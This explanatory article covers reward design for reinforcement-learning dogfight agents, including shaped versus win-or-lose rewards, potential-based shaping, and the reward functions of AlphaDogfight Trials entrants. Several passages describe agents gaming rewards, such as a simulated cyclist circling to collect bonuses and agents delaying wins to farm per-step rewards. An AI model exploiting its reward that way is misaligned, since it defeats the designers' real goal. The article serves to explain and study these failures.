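# Air combat agents trained by reinforcement learning: win-or-lose rewards versus handcrafted reward functions

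## How a simulated dogfight becomes a learning problem

Air combat agents are programs that fly a fighter aircraft against an opponent, which in most research is another program in a simulator. Engineers have worked on them since the 1950s. Early agents followed rules written by experts, or used game theory and optimisation to search for the best manoeuvre. In recent years the field has turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program starts by acting more or less at random, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that collects the most reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based air combat maneuver decision-making*, Xinwei Wang and colleagues (2023) reported hundreds of papers on the subject within five years and called the design of the reward function the core of the subject.

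The designer can reward only the result of the fight, for example with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This is called an outcome-only reward. The designer can also add a handcrafted, or shaped, reward for things during the fight that people believe are useful, such as getting behind the opponent. Both approaches have produced working agents. Teams at the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16s that the American defence research agency DARPA ran in 2020, wrote rewards with the help of fighter pilots. In 2023, a researcher at China's Air Force Engineering University trained an agent on wins, losses and draws alone.

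### States, actions and rewards

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator used in the trials, which covers combat within visual range, meaning close fighting with guns. The state of the fight includes the position, velocity and attitude of both aircraft, their remaining health, and details of the agent's own aircraft such as fuel and thrust. The agent receives all this without sensor noise. It chooses an action 50 times per simulated second, setting each of the four main controls (aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle). A flight model of the F-16 then computes the next state, a step called the transition. Together, the states, actions, transitions and rewards form a Markov decision process, provided that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

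An episode is one fight from start to finish. In this simulator it lasts at most 300 seconds. An aircraft loses when its health reaches zero, either from the opponent's gunfire or from dropping below 1,000 feet. If time runs out first, the fight is a draw. Other simulators are simpler. The one in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) models the aircraft as a single moving point that the agent steers by changing its angle of attack and bank angle, with the throttle always fully open.

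What the agent learns is a policy, a rule that turns the state it observes into an action. In all the cases that follow the policy is a neural network, and during training it usually gives a probability for each possible action instead of one fixed choice. A good policy collects a high return, which is the sum of all rewards in the episode with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

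Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. It makes an early win worth more than a late one and sets how far ahead the agent looks. Pope and colleagues used 0.99. At 50 decisions per second, a reward shrinks to about 60% of its value with each second of delay, so a win ten seconds ahead counts for less than 1% of its full value. With the same discount factor but only ten decisions per second, that win would still count for 37%.

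The opponent's actions also help determine the next state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that treating the opponent as part of the environment is exact while the opponent's policy is frozen, but fails once the opponent is learning too. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, which gives it an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage of training without human pilots or scripted enemies. Past copies are frozen, so each fight against one of them is a Markov decision process. A current copy changes as the agent learns, so a manoeuvre that won earlier in training may later fail against it.

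### Angles, distance and the gun

Three quantities describe most of what matters in a gunfight between two aircraft. The track angle is the angle between the agent's nose and the line to the opponent. The adverse angle is the angle between the opponent's tail and the line from the opponent to the agent, so it is zero when the agent is directly behind. The third quantity is the distance between the aircraft. Some papers, including Zhu and colleagues', call the two angles by their radar terms, antenna train angle and aspect angle.

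Suppose the opponent is flying due north and the agent is 2,000 feet due south of it, at the same height, with its nose pointing 30° to the right of north. The adverse angle is 0°, the best possible, and the track angle is 30°. The agent has the better position but cannot hit the opponent. If it turns its nose 30° to the left, the track angle also falls to 0° and the opponent is in the agent's weapon engagement zone, the region in front of an aircraft where the simulator lets its weapon do damage. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, this zone is a cone 2° wide that reaches from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the nose. While the opponent is inside the cone, it loses health automatically, without the agent pulling a trigger, at a rate of (3,000 − d)/2,500 per second, where d is the distance in feet. The rate is 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet.

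If the opponent turns round and flies south, straight at the agent, the track angle is still zero and the agent is still scoring. But the adverse angle is now 180°, and each aircraft is in the other's cone. Handcrafted rewards often include both angles because the track angle can be the same in a safe chase and a head-on exchange of fire.

### Why the result alone is such a thin signal

A 2° cone requires the nose to point within 1° of the opponent, or about 35 feet to either side at 2,000 feet. If the opponent were equally likely to be in any direction from the agent's nose, it would be inside the cone in about one check in 13,000, and it would also have to be at the right distance. Random flying probably does worse than this, because pointing the nose at the opponent takes a sustained turn. Five seconds of turning takes 250 decisions that must be mostly consistent, and independent random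 control movements mostly cancel out.

An outcome-only reward is the extreme case of a sparse reward, one that is zero at nearly every step. The AlphaDogfight simulator's built-in reward was slightly less sparse because it counted damage and could be given before a win. Even so, Pope and colleagues warned that an agent might never receive any reward and so never learn the task. Random flying does lead to crashes fairly easily, but an agent can learn from crashes to stay above 1,000 feet without learning anything about aiming.

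The severity of the problem depends heavily on the simulator's rules. Zhu and colleagues count a position as advantageous when the distance is in range and both angles are below 60°. A 60° limit on the track angle covers a quarter of all directions, which makes it thousands of times more forgiving than the AlphaDogfight cone. Even so, they report that random exploration rarely finds the reward, because the agent must first perform a long sequence of correct actions. Zhang (2023), in *Maneuver Decision-Making Through Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Without Handcrafted Reward functions*, likewise found that random decisions seldom led to a missile hit. Zhang kept the outcome-only reward and used a curriculum, in which the starting positions progress from easy to hard. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) attributes very inefficient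 exploration and unstable training to reliance on the final result, and adds reward terms for angle, distance and incoming missiles. It also acknowledges that an earlier group had trained agents for combat beyond visual range on kills alone.

A full-length episode contains 15,000 decisions, and the outcome-only reward gives the agent one number for all of them. If the agent wins, a hard turn in the fortieth second may have decided the fight and made most later actions irrelevant, or the agent may have flown badly throughout and won because the opponent hit the ground. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is the problem of credit assignment. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, illustrate it with a football player who receives credit or blame only when someone scores, and so takes a very long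 time to learn which passes were good.

### How the agent improves: PPO and soft actor-critic

The usual tool for credit assignment is a second estimate, learned alongside the policy, of how well things are likely to go from here. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. For the best policy the action values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman,

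Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing that can follow. Through this equation knowledge of a win seeps backwards, from the last moments of the fight to the turn that made it possible. It needs some wins to start from. If every reward so far has been zero, then every estimate can be zero and the equation holds perfectly.

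Two algorithms recur in the air combat cases, and both train a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Zhang used, runs a batch of fights with the current policy, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than the critic predicted, and makes the better ones more probable. It also clips each update. Once the update has raised a better action's probability or lowered a worse one's by a set proportion, commonly 20%, moving it further brings no extra gain, which limits the damage one lucky batch can do to the policy.

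Both Pope and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which stores past experience in a large memory and repeatedly trains on samples from it, so a single rare hit can contribute to many updates. The algorithm also adds a bonus to the reward for the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, so the agent keeps trying alternatives wherever it has no strong reason to prefer one action.

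### Bonuses that change the task

Neither algorithm can learn from a reward that random flying never finds, so designers add bonuses. An obvious choice is a flat bonus for every step the agent spends behind the opponent. If a win is worth 1 and each such step 0.1, then, ignoring the discount, 20 steps are worth 2, twice as much as winning, and at 50 decisions per second they take less than half a second. An agent that can hold the position therefore gets the most reward by postponing its win for as long as possible. In a simulator without a trigger, it would have to keep its nose a degree or two off the target to avoid ending the fight by accident. Discounting does not fix this. With γ = 0.99, staying behind the opponent indefinitely is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, compared with 1 for an immediate win. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that bonuses repeated at every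 step can favour long episodes and late endings. A bonus given only once does not accumulate, though it can still change which course of action yields the most reward.

In a classic real case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

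### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that cannot cause this. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. In a dogfight Φ might be high behind the opponent and low in front of it. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

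F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

and the potential must be zero once the episode has ended. The agent gains when its position improves and pays when it gets worse.

We can work out the total for a short fight in which γ = 1 and the agent passes through three positions with potentials 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 before the fight ends.

| Move | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
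| Second | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Last (fight ends) | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

The bonuses add up to −0.2, which is minus the starting potential. If the agent flies worse from the same start, through potentials of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the bonuses are −0.1, +0.4, −0.2 and, at the end, −0.3, which also add up to −0.2. Each potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the starting potential. The same cancellation occurs in the discounted sum when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, the three bonuses in the table become 0.394, 0.291 and −0.9, and their discounted sum is again −0.2.

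Since every path from a given start loses the same amount, the bonuses cannot change which policy is best. The argument also works one decision at a time, as Klassen shows. Take the Bellman equation above, subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [ r + F + γ · max ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus included, and its solution is the old action value minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. If turning left had a value of 0.5 and turning right 0.3, a potential of 0.2 lowers them to 0.3 and 0.1, and left is still better.

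A designer who wants to encourage the position behind the opponent can set the potential Φ to 0.1 there and to zero everywhere else. With a discount factor γ of 1, the agent gains 0.1 when it arrives and loses 0.1 when it leaves or the fight ends. Unlike with the flat bonus, it gains nothing by staying.

The potential must be zero when the episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each step takes back the potential added by the step before, but no step follows the last one to do the same. If the fight in the table had ended with the potential still at 0.9, the bonuses would have totalled +0.7, and the agent would have had a reason to finish in a good position whether or not it won. In air combat, the potential must also drop to zero when a fight is drawn on time, because running out of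 time is one of the official results.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any bonus of another form may make a worse policy look best. A flat bonus can still be harmless in a particular simulator, for instance when it is tiny compared with the reward for winning, but the designer has to establish this by experiment. The guarantee also assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that in many current systems the bonus changes during training, so the classical theorem does not cover them.

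The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds the best policy, which matters more in practice. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for a broad class of learners, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the initial estimate of the values. Φ therefore speeds up or slows down learning depending on how good an estimate it is. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but a designer who knew that would not need reinforcement learning. In a dogfight, choosing Φ means estimating the chance of winning from every position, which is close to what designers already ask fighter pilots to do.

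Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. They trained PPO agents that could see only part of a small grid to reach a goal beyond a line of lava with one gap. A potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit over the sparse reward, and in early training it more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava. This happened because the potentials were negative and rose towards zero at the goal, but death also ended the episode and so raised the potential to zero. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava earned an immediate +0.5, against about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode the bonuses even out and dying is never the best choice, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this. A dogfight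 designer who gave bad positions a negative potential would create a similar bonus for being shot down.

The same experiments included a bonus like the cyclist's, which rewarded progress but did not penalise retreat. In 20 runs, no agent learned the task. The researchers calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares gave about as much reward as reaching the goal. These numbers from a grid with lava do not carry over to an F-16, but the mechanism does, because it depends only on the arithmetic of the bonus.

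### Shaping with two players

All of this assumes a single learner in a fixed environment, but self-play has two learners. Each player's best policy then depends on what the other does, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the players receive it. The proof relies on the same cancellation as in the table, because with the other players' policies held fixed, shaping subtracts the same constant from the total reward of each of the shaped player's policies. Lu and colleagues also proved this result and its converse, that a bonus of any other form can change the equilibria in some games.

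Potential-based shaping can still change which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a small game in which two agents could take a safe reward of 9, or try to coordinate for 10 at the risk of −10 if their choices did not match. Without shaping, the agents settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A helpful potential raised this to 100%. A misleading one lowered it to 0%, and the agents took the safe reward, which is still an equilibrium. The agents learned to miscoordinate and receive −10 only when the bonus was not potential-based.

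That game was cooperative, and some of its equilibria were better than others for both players. A duel scored +1 and −1 is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and Lu and colleagues note that all equilibria of such a game have the same expected payoff. A misleading potential therefore cannot leave either duellist in an equilibrium with a lower expected payoff than another would give. It can still lead them to fight in a different style, or slow their learning so much that they never get near an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán lists impossibility results that rule out any general guarantee that players who learn separately will reach an equilibrium.

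## AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020: rewards written with fighter pilots

In September 2019 DARPA gave eight teams less than a year to build an agent that could win a simulated dogfight. Every fight was one against one, with guns only. The teams ranged from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin to a firm of four people. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots. The trials were also preparation for Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme whose agents later flew the X-62A, a modified F-16.

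The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and ran the contest, as DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) recount in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled even to fly. On the last day of the final, in August 2020, the four best teams met in matches of 20 fights. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 and then Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. Heron's agent, Falco, then won all five fights against an Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

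Falco had large advantages over Banger. It received the exact position and motion of both aircraft at every moment, while Banger had to follow the opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The teams also used different algorithms, amounts of computing power and control rates, so the ranking alone doesn't show which kind of reward works best. Lockheed Martin's second-placed agent, PHANG-MAN, is more useful for that purpose because Pope and colleagues, who built it, published its reward functions. Like Falco, it won all five fights against a weapons course graduate.

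### A damage score with a two-second horizon

The simulator had a built-in reward based on the damage rate, which is (3,000 − d)/2,500 per second inside the 2° cone. This reward averages the opponent's accumulated damage over the 300 seconds of a full fight, so early damage counts for more than late damage. An agent that has lost all its own health receives no reward.

Pope and colleagues judged a win-or-lose reward too sparse to learn from. With such a reward, a near miss earns as little as flying in the wrong direction.

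Discounting makes the problem worse. At 50 decisions a second, a reward 30 seconds away lies 1,500 decisions in the future. The team's discount factor, γ = 0.99, shrinks that reward to 0.99^1500, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷, of its original value. A common rule of thumb puts an agent's horizon at 1/(1 − γ) decisions, which here means 100 decisions, or two seconds, less time than an F-16 takes to turn around.

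A discount factor of 0.998 would have preserved about 5% of the value of a reward 30 seconds away, but a longer horizon usually makes values harder to estimate. The team kept 0.99 and relied on pilots' knowledge instead. Pilots know that a position behind the opponent leads to shots later, and an agent rewarded immediately for that position doesn't have to discover the connection across hundreds of decisions.

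### The reward terms

PHANG-MAN consists of three low-level policies that fly the aircraft and a policy selector that decides which one is in control. Lockheed Martin built the policies' rewards from a shared set of terms, all given at every decision. Most of the terms contain a logistic function, which goes smoothly from 0 to 1 around a chosen midpoint. The table lists the main terms, where β is a weight that differs between policies.

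| Term | Effect at each decision |
|---|---|
| Relative position | From +1 behind the opponent to −1 in front of it |
| Closure | Closing speed divided by 500 feet per second, counted only behind the opponent and fading out at short range |
| Hitting the opponent | +β when the track angle is below 1° and the distance is about 1,000 to 2,900 feet |
| Being hit | −β when the opponent's nose is within 2° of the agent and the distance is about 400 to 4,100 feet |
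| Low altitude | Up to −4, with the midpoint at 1,300 feet |
| Too close | Up to −2 for following the opponent at less than about 800 feet |

Two of the printed formulas contradict their descriptions in the text, and the table follows the text. The formula for being hit contains two minus signs that cancel, so it would reward the agent for getting shot. The distance factor in the "too close" formula is reversed, so it would penalise the agent for staying more than 800 feet away. A third formula, for closure, omits the penalty described in the text for letting the opponent approach from behind.

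None of these terms is potential-based, so the team had to test whether they led to the right behaviour. One safeguard is that the reward for a hit, like the reward for position, is given at every decision, and it is larger. An agent behind the opponent therefore earns more by shooting than by just following, at least until the opponent is destroyed.

The relative-position term shows how the designers turned a pilot's preference into a number. Let θ be the track angle divided by 180° and φ the adverse angle divided by 180°. Then

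r = (θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1,

where S is a logistic switch that goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the adverse angle passes 90°. Directly behind the opponent, S is almost 0 and the formula reduces to 1 − θ. The agent gets +1 if its nose is on the opponent and less if it points elsewhere. In front of the opponent, S is almost 1, the two θ terms cancel, and −1 is left. A head-on approach with perfect aim therefore scores −1, exactly as bad as having the opponent on one's tail.

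### How the shooters learned to attack head-on

The first low-level policy, control zone, uses all six terms, with β = 3 for hits in both directions. It is named after fighter pilots' term for a cone-shaped region behind an aircraft's tail, about 20° wide at 2,000 feet. The aircraft in front cannot dislodge a pursuer in this region, and the policy learns to reach it and stay in it.

The other two are an aggressive and a conservative shooter. Their rewards drop the closure and "too close" terms and, more importantly, replace the relative-position term with a penalty for track angle alone, −θ^(4/9). The exponent makes the penalty grow fastest near zero. At 10° off target, the penalty is 0.28, compared with 0.06 if it were proportional to the angle, so the agent has a strong incentive to point its nose exactly at the opponent.

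| Position | Control zone: relative position | Shooters: track angle |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind, nose on the opponent | +1 | 0 |
| Directly behind, nose 30° off | +0.83 | −0.45 |
| Off the opponent's wing, nose on the opponent | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on, nose on the opponent | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent directly behind the agent | −1 | −1 |

During a head-on approach, the control zone policy loses a full point at every decision, or 50 points a second, and can stop the loss only by manoeuvring for a better position. A shooter that keeps its nose on the target loses nothing except the penalty for being hit, which applies only while the opponent's nose is within 2° of it. If it turns away under fire, it still takes that penalty until it gets clear, and it gives up the reward for hitting back, so it scores best by continuing head-on against an opponent that aims a little worse.

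Pope and colleagues say both shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, because their rewards had no adverse angle term. The designers had removed this term, which discouraged head-on attacks, but had not added a reward for them. The arithmetic of the rewards makes the explanation convincing, but the team did not test it in isolation, and the starting positions in training also differed. Every shooter fight began with one aircraft already in the other's weapon engagement zone, while the control zone policy started half of its fights from random positions.

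The two shooters differ mainly in how their rewards depend on distance. The conservative one gets about 3 points per decision for a hit anywhere in range, even though the simulator takes off 0.7 of the opponent's health per second at 1,250 feet and only 0.1 at 2,750 feet. The aggressive shooter gets about 3.7 points at the shorter distance and 2.1 at the longer one, still a much smaller difference than the sevenfold one in damage. Its penalty for being hit also rises at close range, while the conservative shooter's penalty is the same at all distances.

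### The selector

The policy selector chooses a low-level policy ten times a second, or once for every five actions of the policy in control. The team trained the low-level policies first and then froze them so they would not change while the selector learned.

The selector's reward stays close to the simulator's damage score. Hits given and received dominate, with β = 5, and a track-angle penalty of at most 1 point keeps the signal from vanishing between shots. The reward also includes the penalty for flying low, because the team found that risky switching between policies could bring the aircraft down even though each policy had separately learned to avoid the ground. The selector uses the same discount factor of 0.99, but it makes only 300 decisions in 30 seconds, so a reward 30 seconds away keeps about 5% of its value. By the rule of thumb, its horizon is ten seconds instead of two.

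Most of the pilots' knowledge is therefore in the low-level policies, which have a very short time horizon. The selector, which chooses between tactics, has a longer horizon and a reward closer to the real score. In evaluation, the selector won at least as often against each opponent as the best of its low-level policies did alone, and considerably more often against many opponents.

### Training, playbacks and revisions

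Training a low-level policy took up to a month, and a selector up to a week, on a cloud machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards. The agents first fought scripted opponents that the team considered easy. Once an agent won more than half of its decided fights, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, single low-level policies and imitations of rival teams' agents. Besides self-play, the agents trained against 30 opponents in all. They fought the difficult ones more often, but each opponent appeared in between 0.2% and 11.7% of the fights.

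The team multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten when training the shooters. Fights had often ended soon after the first hit, sometimes after a single step, which left few examples of shooting in the agent's memory.

The team reached the published reward terms and their weights by trial and error, not from theory. Experts, including a former pilot, watched a few playbacks of each low-level policy and judged its behaviour by eye. The team then changed the reward, trained again and repeated the process. It also benchmarked the agent in 25 matches against each of five opponents and used the results to guide further changes. For example, many crashes against one opponent suggested that the agent needed better low-altitude tactics.

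When run on a different type of graphics processor, the same network gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences built up until some wins became losses, so the team cut the state values to six decimal places and the actions to two.

### What the evaluation shows about the selector's reward

Pope and colleagues compared 13 versions of the complete agent over 300 fights each, 100 against each of three opponents. The opponents were the first version of the agent and the two shooters flying alone, which the team chose because they resembled earlier versions of competitors' agents. The rows below total the results for four versions.

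| Version | Selector's reward | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hits, altitude, adverse angle | 157 | 38 | 105 | +52 |
| 9b (entered in the final) | Hits, altitude, track angle | 191 | 52 | 57 | +134 |
| 10 | Hits only | 150 | 91 | 59 | +91 |
| 11b | Hits, altitude, track angle | 184 | 58 | 58 | +126 |

Version 10 comes closest in the paper to testing whether the selector needed rewards beyond the damage score. It lost about as rarely as 9b and 11b, but far more of its fights ended in draws instead of wins. This makes sense if it learned from hits alone to avoid being shot but got too little guidance on how to reach the next firing position.

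The comparison with version 11b is fairer because both used the same three low-level policies, but they differed in their mix of starting positions as well as their reward. Chance could also account for some of the difference. If the 300 fights were independent, each total would have a standard error of about 14, and a single extra day of training raised version 9 from +116 to +134. The figures are modest evidence that a small, frequent reward helped the selector. They don't show how well an agent would learn from damage alone from the start, since even version 10 relied on low-level policies with full handcrafted rewards.

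### Why PHANG-MAN lost the final

Heron's agent, Falco, usually shot down PHANG-MAN in the first exchange of head-on fire, but typically had only a little health left. PHANG-MAN scored 7% more hits, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept its nose on the target.

The simulator's damage formula makes those last few hundred feet valuable. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at about 370 knots each, so the gap between them closes at 1,250 feet per second. It passes through the zone from 3,000 to 500 feet in two seconds. The damage over those two seconds adds up to exactly 1, so an agent with perfect aim can destroy an undamaged opponent in a single pass. An agent that stops shooting at 800 feet does only 0.77 damage, and its opponent survives.

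Pope and colleagues suspect that the tenfold health in training was the cause. With that much health, no single pass could decide a fight, and a good position for the next exchange was worth more than a few extra hits. They also point out that neither the agent's inputs nor its reward included the opponent's remaining health, so it could not detect when it had nearly won.

The reward formulas suggest another cause. As printed, the reward for a hit falls as the range closes, to half at 1,000 feet and about 2% at 800 feet, although the simulator's damage keeps rising until 500 feet. The penalty for being hit stays almost at full strength until about 400 feet. In a head-on exchange at 800 feet, the selector would gain about 0.1 point per decision for hitting and lose 5 for being hit, so the reward favours breaking off. Other formulas in the paper contain misprints, so this one may too, but it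 fits what happened in the final. If it is correct, PHANG-MAN lost partly because its designers gave little reward for close-range hits that did heavy damage in the contest.

When PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange, it could generally gain and hold the better position. Its builders defend its style by arguing that this would make it a more trustworthy wingman in real situations, where self-preservation matters most.

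### The other approaches in the contest

Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company that finished third, also relied on pilots. *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) lists handcrafted rewards, objective functions designed by pilots, and a hierarchy with separate policies for snap shots and tracking. Aurora's curriculum started the agent directly behind its opponent, then in other favourable positions, then in neutral and defensive ones, and finally directly in front. The team noted that such a curriculum requires more design work on both the rewards and the environment, so in its experience a curriculum and handcrafted rewards were used together.

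The contest's organisers, DeMay and colleagues, took the opposite view. They warn that reward shaping often encourages unintended behaviour and limits how good a policy the agent can find, because the developer has written part of the solution in advance. They trained their own agents with a curriculum and self-play, and argue that a well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary. Their strongest agent, AlphaMav0, learned by self-play without human input. Lockheed Martin's agent came only sixth on the first day of the final, when the competitors fought the laboratory's agents, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). This shows that the laboratory's agents were useful opponents, but DeMay and colleagues report no experiment that compares a curriculum with shaping, so their case rests on general argument and their own experience.

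### Heron's simpler reward

Heron disclosed far less than Lockheed Martin. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported that Ben Bell, who co-led the project, said on the day of the victory that the team meant to publish details of its training later that year. The fullest account of Falco's reward comes from Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), in which the company's vice president, Brett Darcey, described a "relatively simple" scheme based on the track angle and the distance to the target, plus some other things built on those two. So Falco also learned from a handcrafted reward rather than from wins and losses alone, though its reward had much less in it than Lockheed Martin's.

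The team began with soft actor-critic, the algorithm Lockheed Martin used, and switched to PPO in early 2020 when the agents stopped improving. The agent it entered had 31 years of simulated flight time, or nearly 10 billion decisions at ten per second. In Host's *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, Darcey credited the victory to using reinforcement learning for everything from handling the aircraft to tactics, whereas rivals had used expert rules or hierarchies.

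Bell gave two further reasons in *DARPA*, Aviation Week's account of the final. Heron trained Falco against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft, so that it would not specialise in beating one type of opponent. Heron also emphasised smoothness and controlled the aircraft only about ten times a second. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, had raised its control zone policy from 10 to 50 decisions a second after an early version. When Falco fought Lockheed Martin's agent, the two aircraft often pointed their noses at each other, and Falco won because it held its opponent in the narrow cone for slightly more of the time.

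Falco became known for its head-on attacks. Darcey said the team never told it to shoot head-on. Darcey explained that as the agents in the league mastered ordinary manoeuvring, it became hard to get behind an opponent, and more and more fights ended in draws. The agents with high win rates had learned to shoot at the first pass instead, and Heron picked those agents.

This account fits the arithmetic of a head-on pass, but the reward was probably not neutral. Neither of the two quantities Darcey named, track angle and distance, distinguishes the opponent's nose from its tail. Flying straight at an oncoming opponent keeps the track angle at zero and shrinks the distance as fast as possible, so a reward built on these quantities would favour a head-on approach, much as the reward of Lockheed Martin's shooters did. Neither reward included winning, but the league selected agents by how often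 they won. Falco learned to fly and aim from a simple handcrafted reward, and the results of fights helped decide which tactics survived.

Early in 2021, Sungho, a flight-simulator tournament winner who flew under the name Ace, became the first human to shoot down Falco, doing so in one of five fights. Heron attributed this to Ace's ability to learn from one fight to the next, which Falco lacked, according to Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021).

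### How pilots judged the head-on attack

Falco flew straight at its opponents and sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Flying this way, it tallied 213 kills and 16 deaths against the other agents. American training rules forbid these tactics, requiring pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and not to fire at an opponent from nearly head-on. The distance rule exists mainly to prevent accidents, but it is also useful in war because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

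A Navy squadron commander assessed Falco's head-on gun attacks in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*. In a real head-on pass, a pilot has about three seconds to track the target, judge the range, aim ahead of it and shoot, while avoiding a collision. Pilots cannot practise this, and the commander considered it a low-probability shot for a human, but Falco managed it repeatedly. By the commander's count, Falco made 15 valid gun attacks in the five fights against Banger, who made none. The commander was impressed by Falco's aim and its efficient use of speed and height, but stressed that it had perfect information.

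Banger similarly said that pilots carry their training habits into combat, and that Falco could exploit their reluctance to fly into such a position. Banger would "love to have" an autonomous aircraft take that shot at a real enemy, and did not dismiss the tactic as a trick of the simulator.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad a loss is compared with how good a win is. Bell told Sandboxx News, in *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, that Falco gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and to its own risk, and would go into a head-on pass with a 51% chance of a kill. That is the right choice if a loss counts as much as a win and the alternative is a draw. If losing the aircraft counted ten times as much as destroying the opponent's, the pass would be worth flying only if the chance of a kill were above 91%. Bell said Heron could adjust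 the agent to protect itself more.

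## Zhejiang University, 2021: one agent trained with and without handcrafted rewards

The AlphaDogfight Trials could not isolate the effect of the reward because the teams differed in many other ways. Zhu and colleagues, at Zhejiang University in China, made a more direct comparison by training soft actor-critic agents in one simulator and varying only the reward. The outcome agent (SAC-s) learned from a simple reward based on winning or losing. The shaped agent (SAC-r) received the same reward plus a handcrafted penalty for poor angles and distance. For a third agent, HSAC, the team faded this penalty out during training.

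### The simulator and its rewards

Each simulated aircraft is a 150 kg drone without a gun. It wins as soon as it is between 200 and 3,000 metres from its opponent with both the track angle and the adverse angle below 60°. The limit on the adverse angle rules out Falco's head-on attack, so every agent has to get behind its opponent. An aircraft loses if its opponent meets the same conditions, if it pulls more than 10 g, or if it leaves the permitted range of speeds and heights.

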